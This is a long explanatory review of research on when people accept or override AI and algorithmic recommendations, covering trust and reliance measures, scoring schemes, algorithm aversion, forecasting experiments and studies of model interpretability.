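# When people accept or override AI recommendations: confidence, understanding and the quality of the decision

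## Trust, reliance and how appropriate reliance is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. A dermatologist judges a skin lesion with a classifier's prediction on the screen, a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default, and someone with a tax question asks a chatbot. Each can accept the recommendation or override it. This arrangement is common even where the machine is more accurate on average than the people it advises. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the usual reason, which is that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can take legal and ethical responsibility for a decision.

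Research on how people treat automated recommendations is older than the current generation of AI. Researchers first studied autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, then statistical classifiers, and then large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

Because people and machines both make mistakes, people do best when they accept the recommendations that are right and reject those that are wrong. This is called appropriate reliance. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. If the person and the machine err on different cases, choosing well between their answers can produce complementarity, in which the two together decide better than either would alone. To find out how close people come to this, researchers need to measure what people do with advice, but they disagree about how to measure it.

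### An attitude and an act

Many studies ask users how much they trust a system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that a system will help achieve the user's goals in an uncertain situation where something is at stake. Earlier writers had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See organised these meanings with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of this chain, when the user accepts or rejects what the system recommends.

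Factors other than trust can also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or may have more confidence in her own skill. Lee and See began with failures caused by too much reliance and by too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

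People's trust in a program can differ from their reliance on it. A claims handler whose employer makes her process every file with a program she thinks poorly of would report low trust on a questionnaire, but her files would show high reliance. A colleague might trust the same program highly because it nearly always agrees with him. He would have given the same answers without it, so his agreement is no evidence that he would follow it when they disagreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, describes both patterns.

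Like the claims handler, students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI despite having little trust in it. They attributed their low trust to its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. Interviews cannot establish how common this combination is. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), however, reported trust correlated moderately with following the AI's advice (r = 0.425). More generally, trust may influence reliance, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*).

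Some studies measure people's intention to use a system, which lies between their attitude towards it and their behaviour. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, asked 134 industrial decision-makers how willing they would be to use a system for later decisions. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, and only a record of the recommendations they accepted and rejected could confirm those predictions.

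### Answer, advice, revision

The usual experiment comes from psychological research on human advice, where the decision-maker is called the "judge" and the source of advice the "adviser". The participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and may then revise the answer. Researchers call this the sequential design.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical experiment. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They earned a bonus of 12 cents for each correct decision but weren't told during the task which answers were correct. The AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 so that it was wrong on half of them, which gave them enough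 wrong advice to study. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was.

In the concurrent design, the advice appears together with the question and the participant answers once. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer it because many real decisions are made that way, and because people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. In their reanalysis of an image-classification experiment, participants who first had to answer alone followed the AI less, and ended up less accurate, than those who saw the advice from the start, which suggests that the choice of design matters. The drawback of the concurrent design is that researchers don't know what the participant would have answered without help. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the sequential design, and a few of those also used the concurrent one.

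Experimenters also decide whether to show participants the correct answers during the experiment. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the better record gave no advantage. Results from experiments with feedback may therefore not apply to experiments without it, or vice versa.

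### Eight outcomes, three scoring schemes

A first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. To see how scoring schemes differ, suppose a person and a machine each classify 100 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Both are right on 50, only the machine on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on 20. The machine alone scores 70 and the person alone 60. After seeing the machine's advice, the person keeps her answer whenever it matches the machine's. In the 20 cases where only the machine is right, she switches to its answer in 14. In the 10 cases where only she is right, she keeps her answer in 4.

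The table shows how these cases fall, with the labels that Raees and Papangelis give for three schemes in use.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 20 | over-reliance | not scored | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial under-reliance |
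| wrong | right | wrong | 6 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 14 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 4 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
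| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not scored | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 50 | appropriate reliance | not scored | beneficial reliance |

The traditional scheme uses only the advice and the final answer. The person in the example accepted 26 of the machine's 30 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 87%. But in 20 of those cases she had already given the same wrong answer, so the recommendation did not change it.

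Schemmer and colleagues designed the appropriateness scheme to remove this confusion. They exclude the four outcomes in which the first answer and the advice agree because, they argue, nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the machine or on herself. They also see an ethical difference between a machine that leads someone into an error and one that fails to correct an error she had already made. Under their scheme, she over-relied in 6 out of a possible 10 cases. However, wrong advice that confirms a wrong first answer may discourage a second look, and the scheme doesn't count that harm.

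The dominance scheme, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Cabitza and colleagues, keeps all eight outcomes and sorts them by whether the machine's influence helped or hurt. Its terms can mislead, because it uses "beneficial over-reliance" for switching from a wrong answer to correct advice, which almost everyone else would call appropriate reliance.

Researchers have not settled on one scheme for measuring appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies in the review, ten used the traditional scheme, ten the appropriateness scheme and two the dominance scheme. Twenty of the 22 tested laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI, so even studies that share a scheme can be hard to compare with each other or with professional practice.

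### The formulas

The common measures are all fractions, and they differ mainly in what goes underneath the line.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 |
| Switch rate | answers changed to match the advice ÷ cases where first answer and advice differ | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 |
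| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 |
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all cases | 68 ÷ 100 = 0.68 |

For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

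If someone values a house at $200,000, sees a machine's estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the machine's estimate and 1 if she adopts it entirely. Like the agreement rate and the switch rate, the weight of advice measures how much people rely on advice, but not whether they were right to rely on it.

The 68 right answers in the example are the 50 on which the person and the machine were both right, the 14 good switches and the 4 good refusals. With the machine's help, the person's score rose from 60 to 68. She would have scored 70 if she had accepted every recommendation, and 80 if she had picked the right side in every disagreement. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the result is better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Her result doesn't meet that standard, because the machine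 alone scores 70.

Figliè and colleagues list three tests that researchers use for over-reliance, and the tests give different results for her. The first counts her reliance as excessive because her acceptance rate of 90% exceeds the machine's accuracy of 70%. The other two do not, because she accepted wrong advice less often than right advice (87% against 91%), and the machine's advice led her to abandon right answers less often than to correct wrong ones (60% against 70%). A report that "users over-relied on the AI" means little unless the reader knows which test the researchers used.

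Real participants tend to defer less than she did. In the hotel-review experiment, those who saw the bare advice had a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.72. Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten datasets covering over 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the advice contradicted them, people adopted it in 34% of cases where it was correct and resisted it in 80% of cases where it was incorrect. The AI was right 77% of the time, and correct contradictions (21% of all cases) outnumbered incorrect ones (13%). People and the AI therefore disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. People reached the right answer in roughly 17 or 18 of these, and would have reached it in 21 by always following the advice.

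### When to follow the advice

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) base their account on an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, her own answer and the AI's, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. If the two answers differ and all mistakes are equally bad, she follows the AI whenever, given what she can see, it is more likely to be right than she is.

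Suppose she is 60% sure that a review is genuine, and a machine that is right on 80% of such reviews calls it fake. If fakes and genuine reviews are equally common and the two judges err independently, the probability that the machine is right is

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so she should switch. In 27% of such disputes the machine will turn out to be wrong, and a researcher who scores by outcomes will then record over-reliance, although she chose correctly on what she knew.

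Guo and colleagues also object that scoring by outcomes treats a mistake on a nearly even choice the same as a gross misjudgement, and that it can produce contradictory diagnoses. In the worked example, the person scored 68 and the machine alone would have scored 70, which suggests that she should have followed its advice more. But 26 of her 32 final errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she should have followed it less.

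They look only at disagreements and split the loss in two. Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The person in the example sided with the machine in 20 of 30 disagreements. Someone with perfect judgement would also have sided with it in 20, though not the same 20. Her reliance loss is therefore zero, and the entire gap between 68 and 80 is discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would be poor advice if she could learn to judge better when to override it.

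The figure of 80 assumes that the reviews contain enough information to settle every dispute. With less information, the best attainable score is lower. If the reviews contain no useful information, she does best by always deferring to the machine, because it is right in two out of three disputes. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people's performance with what a rational person could have achieved with the same information. This standard is fairer than perfection but harder to calculate.

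### The same reliance, different decisions

Schoeffer and colleagues argue that researchers too often treat a change in reliance as a change in the quality of decisions. If a machine is right on 7 of 10 recommendations and a person follows 7 of the 10, her final accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, even though the amount of reliance is the same in each case. She gets all ten decisions right if she follows the 7 correct recommendations, but only 4 right if she follows all 3 wrong ones and 4 of the correct ones.

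People can also reach the same accuracy by relying on a machine in different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half the recommendations of a machine that is right 70% of the time. They cannot tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, so their decisions are 50% accurate. With one type of explanation, they follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With another, they follow 90%, and the 10% they override are all correct, so every override is a mistake. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would call the two explanations equally good, though the first improved people's judgement and the second only made them more compliant.

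To separate the two effects, they compare the final accuracy with the worst and best results possible at the same level of acceptance:

quality of reliance = (final accuracy − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

In the hotel-review example, a person who accepts 90% of recommendations from a 70%-accurate machine will have a final accuracy between 60% and 80%. Her accuracy of 68% is 40% of the way up that range, which gives a quality of 0.4. Accepting 90% at random would give 66% on average, so her own judgement added about two correct answers per hundred.

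Two results from this framework help interpret experiments. If a machine is 90% accurate, a person who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations cannot beat it, however well she chooses which to reject. In a small sample, a person can also beat the machine by luck. If the machine is right on 7 of 10 recommendations, someone who follows 7 of the 10 at random will outscore it about 18% of the time.

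### Calibration and discrimination

To apply the acceptance rule, a person needs an estimate of how likely the machine is to be right in the current case. Many systems display this estimate as a confidence score, which can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the average level of confidence.

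The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The researcher groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. Zero is the best possible score. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to "area under the curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

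Three hypothetical systems each get 70 of 100 answers right. System A reports 70% confidence in every answer. System B reports 95% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 85% in the other 50, of which 25 are right. System C gives the same answers as B but reports 90% confidence in the first group and 50% in the second.

| System | Expected calibration error | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
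| A: always 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B: 95% or 85% | 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.20 | 0.74 |
| C: 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.74 |

The 0.74 comes from pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 1,125 pairs, and the two tie in 850. Each tie counts as half, so the area is (1,125 + 425) ÷ 2,100. B and C have the same area because relabelling the groups doesn't change their order.

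Suppose a user is right 60% of the time on every kind of case, knows this, and takes each system's displayed score at face value. With A, she always follows the machine because 70% beats 60%, and she gets 70 of 100 cases right. With B, she also always follows it, because even the weaker group is labelled 85%, and she again gets 70 right. With C, she follows the machine on the 90% group and keeps her own answer on the 50% group, which gives 45 plus 30, or 75, right answers. A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her choose which recommendations to reject. B's scores distinguish the two groups, but they are too inflated for a user who takes them literally to tell which recommendations to reject.

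The same two measures apply to people's confidence in their own answers. Lee and See drew a similar distinction for trust, using "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capability, and "resolution" for how finely trust varies as capability varies. Somebody with the right average level of trust but poor resolution trusts a system about equally on tasks it does well and tasks it does badly. Berger and colleagues found both problems in their ten datasets. People could not distinguish well enough between correct and incorrect advice, and they used too little advice overall.

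### Errors in opposite directions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice despite better evidence or one's own correct judgement. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it outperforms the alternative. Raees and Papangelis link automation bias to a belief that the system is superior, and algorithm aversion to faith in one's own ability or a low opinion of the system's advice.

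Both terms refer to tendencies, so a single bad decision is not evidence of either, and even a consistent pattern can be ambiguous. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets ignored two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them, which could reflect an aversion to algorithms or equally a tendency to stick to their first answers whoever advised them. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with human advisers. Jones and colleagues made such a comparison and found the opposite of aversion, with chatbots persuading participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. However, the human advisers were other participants making their own case, so the gap may owe as much to the chatbots' skill in argument as to any preference for machines.

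## Forecasting models: how visible errors and user control affect acceptance

Much of the evidence on algorithm aversion comes from statistical forecasting models, which are far simpler than chatbots. A person predicts a number, a model predicts the same number from the same facts, and the person decides whose prediction to use. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the tendency and proposed that it occurs because people lose confidence in a model faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes.

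### Betting on a model after watching it

Five experiments included more than 2,300 people in total. In three, participants played a business school's admissions officer and used application details such as test scores and interview ratings to predict how well past students had done relative to their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports.

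Most participants began with 10 or 15 practice forecasts. In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to see the results of the model's forecasts, the human's, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus in the official round would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's, and the choice applied to every forecast in that round. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was a stranger who had done the task earlier.

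The model was better at both tasks. Its predictions of the students' success correlated at 0.53 with the real outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions, and the participants' average error was 15% to 29% larger. In the airline passenger task, the participants' error was almost twice the model's. People in every condition would have earned more, on average, by betting on the model.

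In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were nevertheless less likely to bet on it. Of the participants who watched both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. Even those who did bet on it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although this difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment. The effect was not always large. In the bigger airline experiment, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect forecasts, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had.

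Inflated expectations may explain part of the drop. In that experiment, participants who had not practiced expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17, when the true figures were about 6 and 2. Practice roughly halved both estimates, so people noticed that the task was harder than they had thought. Yet their general confidence in the model fell in all four experiments, while their confidence in the human fell significantly in only one.

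### A small amount of control

Participants also said that people were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This suggested that people might dislike a model's rigidity and might accept the model if they could step in when they thought it was wrong. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this idea by letting some participants change the model's forecasts. One task was the airline ranking. In the other, participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and the researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

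| Task and participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maths test, 288 in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount) |
| Airline ranking, 1,040 online | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount) |
| Maths test, 816 online | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (each forecast by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) |

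The amount of control hardly affected whether people chose to use the model. Almost as many chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10. An adjustment of 2 percentiles is very small compared with the average error of 17.5. People who could adjust the online maths forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by only 5 on average.

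Accuracy improved in both maths experiments because more people used the model, not because their changes to its forecasts were good. In another experiment on the maths task, with 818 people, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on themselves, 20.3 for those who saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely, 17.9 for those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and 18.2 for those who used them unchanged. The last two figures are not statistically different.

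A rough calculation combines these errors with the shares in the bottom row of the table. If 47% of people use the unchanged model and the rest use their own forecasts, the average error is about 21.5 percentiles. If 70% use the model with a limit on changes, it is about 19.9. The calculation is only illustrative, because people who choose a model may also be more careful forecasters.

Giving people more freedom to change the model's forecasts was less useful. In the airline experiment, people who could change 10 forecasts by any amount chose the model as often as people with a 5-rank limit, but they ended up no more accurate than those who couldn't change it at all. Wide limits may be useful when the forecaster has information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Fildes and colleagues (2009) on forecasters in supply-chain companies, whose large adjustments reduced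 error while their small ones didn't help, so a tight limit would have blocked the useful changes.

Control also affected how satisfied people said they were with the process. In the 818-person experiment, the researchers assigned everyone a method for the first ten forecasts. Participants who had to use the unchanged model were the least satisfied. After learning their results, only they became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their results were slightly better than the others'. When everyone chose a method for the next round, 30% of those who had been free to make changes picked the unchanged model, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it.

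### Evidence of the opposite preference

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict these findings. In six experiments, laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, even though they couldn't see how the algorithm worked and gave too little weight to advice in general.

One proposed way to reconcile these findings is that people favour algorithms at first and turn against them after seeing errors. The first Dietvorst experiments fit this account, because participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human. The later experiments fit less well, because most participants refused to use the model unchanged even though they had seen only a statement of its average error and none of its forecasts.

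Another possibility is that people resist an algorithm mainly when it would replace their own judgement. Participants in the 2015 experiments were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, though these results come from separate experiments. Seeing the model's errors reduced bets on it in both cases, so a preference for their own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

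Expertise matters too, but it seems to reduce the use of advice from any source. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) summarises research, including work by Logg and colleagues, in which more knowledgeable people rejected recommendations from both algorithms and humans. The participants in the Dietvorst experiments were mostly students and online workers, so expertise cannot explain their aversion.

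The form of the choice probably explains more. Logg and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which lets people move part of the way towards a recommendation, whereas the Dietvorst experiments usually made them hand over the whole task or keep all of it. In the laboratory maths experiment, people much like those who refused to be bound by the model were heavily influenced by it as advice. Those who saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked gave answers that were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who had to choose between the model and themselves and who forecast without seeing it.

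### The adviser's label

In van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, 46 online participants checked X-rays for broken bones and agreed or disagreed with advice labelled as coming from either AI or other participants. They agreed with 82% of correct advice and 26% of incorrect advice, and the label made no detectable difference to these rates. If people had a general preference for or against machines, the label should have changed how often they followed identical advice.

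People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice labelled as AI than to advice labelled as human, and a mathematical model of their choices suggested that they demanded more evidence before deciding. The extra caution persisted in a second experiment, in which the human advice was said to come from expert radiologists. Van Maanen and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but it does not meet the definition used here, because people accepted AI advice as often as human advice.

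Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022) found a similar result for medical advice to the public in *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*. They asked 494 US residents without medical training whether a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes needed professional care. A mock symptom-checker app then contradicted whatever they had said. Depending on the group, the app showed a picture of a doctor, an icon representing AI or a plain company logo.

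In all, 78% of participants switched to the app's answer. Neither picture changed this rate or people's reported trust, although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. People who were certain of their own answer switched somewhat less often, but 19 of the 34 who had said they were 100% certain (56%) still switched.

The app was designed to give some participants wrong advice. An expert panel had judged that the man, who had athlete's foot, could treat himself, but the app advised participants who began with that answer that he should see a doctor. People followed the app whether it advised more care or less. They switched answers far more often than people in the datasets of Berger and colleagues, perhaps because they judged a single unfamiliar case with little at stake. The trial can't show how they would treat an app after seeing it fail.

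### Knowing one's own accuracy

People may also reject a machine for the sensible reason that they are better on some cases, which the all-or-nothing bet can't reveal. Liang and colleagues built a task with such cases, in which participants judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Participants were correct about 95% of the time on easy trials and about 52% on hard ones, barely better than guessing. An aid was correct 70% of the time on both, and the researchers told participants so.

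In the main experiment, 162 students could request the aid's answer by pressing a key and waiting one second. They requested it on 8% of easy trials and on 30% to 40% of hard ones. The 40% figure came from students who had practised on hard trials and had therefore learned how badly they did without help. Showing students their own accuracy after each block of trials did not increase requests overall.

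Easy and hard trials were equally common, so an unaided person would score about 73% or 74% overall, and someone who always followed the aid would score 70%. Someone who used the aid on every hard trial and no easy ones would score between 82% and 83%. The students scored 95% on easy trials and 61% on hard ones, or 78% overall. They achieved complementarity, but only about half of the possible improvement over working unaided.

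Liang and colleagues tried to close the gap with another 65 students. They told half the students that using the aid on the hard images would give 70% accuracy, and after each block told them how much better they would have done by doing so. These students requested the aid on 56% of hard trials, compared with 47% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants said they wanted to compete with the aid. Others may have hoped to improve with practice, or disliked the wait.

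Among 73 participants who had tried the aid on easy trials near the start, where they could see for themselves whether it was right, those who saw more errors did not go on to use it noticeably less on hard trials. Liang and colleagues think the stated accuracy of 70% had prepared people for mistakes. But participants in the later Dietvorst experiments also knew the model's average error, and many rejected it. A more likely explanation is that the dot task made it obvious on which trials people needed the aid, and let them use it only on those.

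### When advice gets worse

The quality of a system's advice can also change while people are using it. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked 131 people, at Paderborn University and online, either to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones or to classify abstract shapes. Participants first did the task alone. In a later session, they received advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

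Performance fell when the advice got worse and recovered when the advice improved. Peters and Scharlau measured it with d′ (d-prime), which expresses how well a person separates two categories, with 0 meaning not at all. The average was about 2.0 before the bad period, between 1.3 and 1.4 during it, and 2.0 again afterwards. People accepted 86% of correct advice and 45% of incorrect advice, so they were not simply obeying, but they still accepted too many errors to keep their performance from falling.

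The paper is inconsistent about how reported trust changed. Its abstract says that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but its results and discussion say the opposite. In *AI study shows*, a Paderborn University press release, Peters says that people trusted the AI less and distrusted it more, and that neither rating recovered when the advice improved. The abstract is therefore probably wrong, though the signs in the paper's regression tables, read in the usual way, indicate a rise in trust. If trust did fall and stay low, people kept benefiting from advice they said they trusted less.

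Participants who reported more trust in the AI gained more from correct advice (r = 0.38) and lost more from incorrect advice (r = −0.39). Higher trust therefore went with following the AI more in general, not with knowing when to follow it.

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning would help. They told all participants that the AI was good but could make errors, and told half of them to also stay cautious, use their intuition and decide for themselves when to rely on it. This sceptical instruction barely changed how often people accepted advice (77% against 78%). It slightly reduced the benefit of correct advice and gave no clear protection against incorrect advice. The overall loss was small, and one of the four versions of the experiment showed a gain, so the instruction seems to have done very little.

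A warning about AI error may have effects that acceptance rates don't measure. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells, with an AI that was wrong about one mix. In the first phase, people who had been given information about AI error misclassified 32% of the images with that mix, compared with 35% for people who had not. In the second phase, the informed group misclassified 15% and the other group 24%. The information did little to stop people following the AI's mistakes at first, but those who received it seem to have absorbed less of the AI's bias.

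### Which effects are stable

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts has a more dependable effect on acceptance than any other feature in these experiments. It raised the share of people choosing a model by 21 to 44 percentage points across two tasks. However, the evidence comes from one research team and from laypeople, and it concerns the decision to adopt a model, which people make less often than the decision to accept a single recommendation. Adjustment also improves accuracy if the permitted changes are small and the model is more accurate than its users.

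Visible errors reduce acceptance when people must either commit to a model or reject it. The effect is weaker or absent when they can take advice case by case, as in the dot task. Even then, feedback can make people more discriminating, as it did in the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues.

The effect of accuracy depends on how people learn about it. People follow correct advice more than incorrect advice when they can partly check it against the case, but telling them a system's average accuracy often fails to persuade them to use one that outperforms them. Source labels have the least consistent effect. Labels increased the weight people gave to advice in Logg and colleagues' experiments but made no detectable difference to acceptance in the X-ray and symptom-checker experiments, so a stated preference for human or machine advisers is a poor guide to whose advice people will take.

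## House prices and skin cancer: seeing how a model works and feeling that one understands it

A common proposal for helping people decide when to follow a model is to show them how it works. Someone who can see which facts a model uses, and how much weight it gives each one, should be able to notice when it is wrong. Researchers call a model interpretable if people can understand it. Some build models simple enough to display in full, while others keep a complex model and add an explanation to each recommendation, such as a chart of the facts that raised or lowered a score.

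To find out whether this works, researchers must define understanding, and experiments have used at least three definitions: how well users say they understand the system, whether they can predict its output in a new case, and whether they can spot its errors and give a better answer. A user can meet one definition without meeting the others. For example, a driver may feel that she understands her satellite navigation but be unable to predict its route, or she may predict the route exactly but fail to notice that it leads to a closed bridge.

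### Guessing what apartments sold for

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) measured prediction and error-spotting separately in four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. The model multiplied each figure describing an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and added up the results. It explained 82% of the variation in prices.

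The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The researchers randomly assigned about four-fifths of them to one of four versions of the model, and the rest had no model. The model used either two facts (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, which also included bedrooms, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. The screen either showed the model's coefficients or hid them, which made the model a "black box". Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment, and the two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

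Participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers used the difference between the guess and the model's prediction to measure how well participants could predict the model, and the difference between the final estimate and the model's prediction to measure how closely they followed it.

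The last two apartments exposed a flaw in the model: it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.5 million. The second and third bathrooms accounted for $700,000 of that. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but they were confident the prediction was much too high.

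People who saw the two coefficients were much better than the other groups at predicting the model's output. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw none. The average prediction error differed by up to $129,000 between versions.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely on the ten ordinary apartments, where following it would have made them more accurate. The accuracy of their own estimates also hardly varied between versions of the model, with the largest difference about $16,000, or 1% of the average price. All four groups with a model did better than the group without one, and worse than the model alone. People who saw the simple model's coefficients rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people with the eight-fact black box did. They did not act on this confidence,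 and the difference did not reappear in the next experiment.

On the three-bathroom apartment, seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the model. Their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people with a black box, and people who saw the two-fact model's coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average. On the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients made larger errors than people with a black box, and people with no model made smaller errors than either group. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave nearly the same results.

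### Why visible workings might hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they proposed two causes. One is information overload, in which people busy with the coefficients overlook the apartment's odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen. Participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who knew the coefficients had guessed accurately, so they were looking at a number that was too high. People with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout.

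In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, then revised their estimates with a model's help. Seeing the coefficients no longer made people worse at correcting the model. Both proposed causes can explain this, because people had already studied each apartment on its own and the number that stayed on the screen was their own first estimate. People still gave the simple visible model no more weight than the complex hidden one.

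In the fourth experiment, with 800 participants, the researchers tried to separate the two causes. They dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so nobody could anchor on that guess. They also showed half the participants a red message beside each unusual apartment that pointed out its odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to consider it. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole cause. With the message, people corrected the model more, and those who saw the coefficients did about as well as those who did not.

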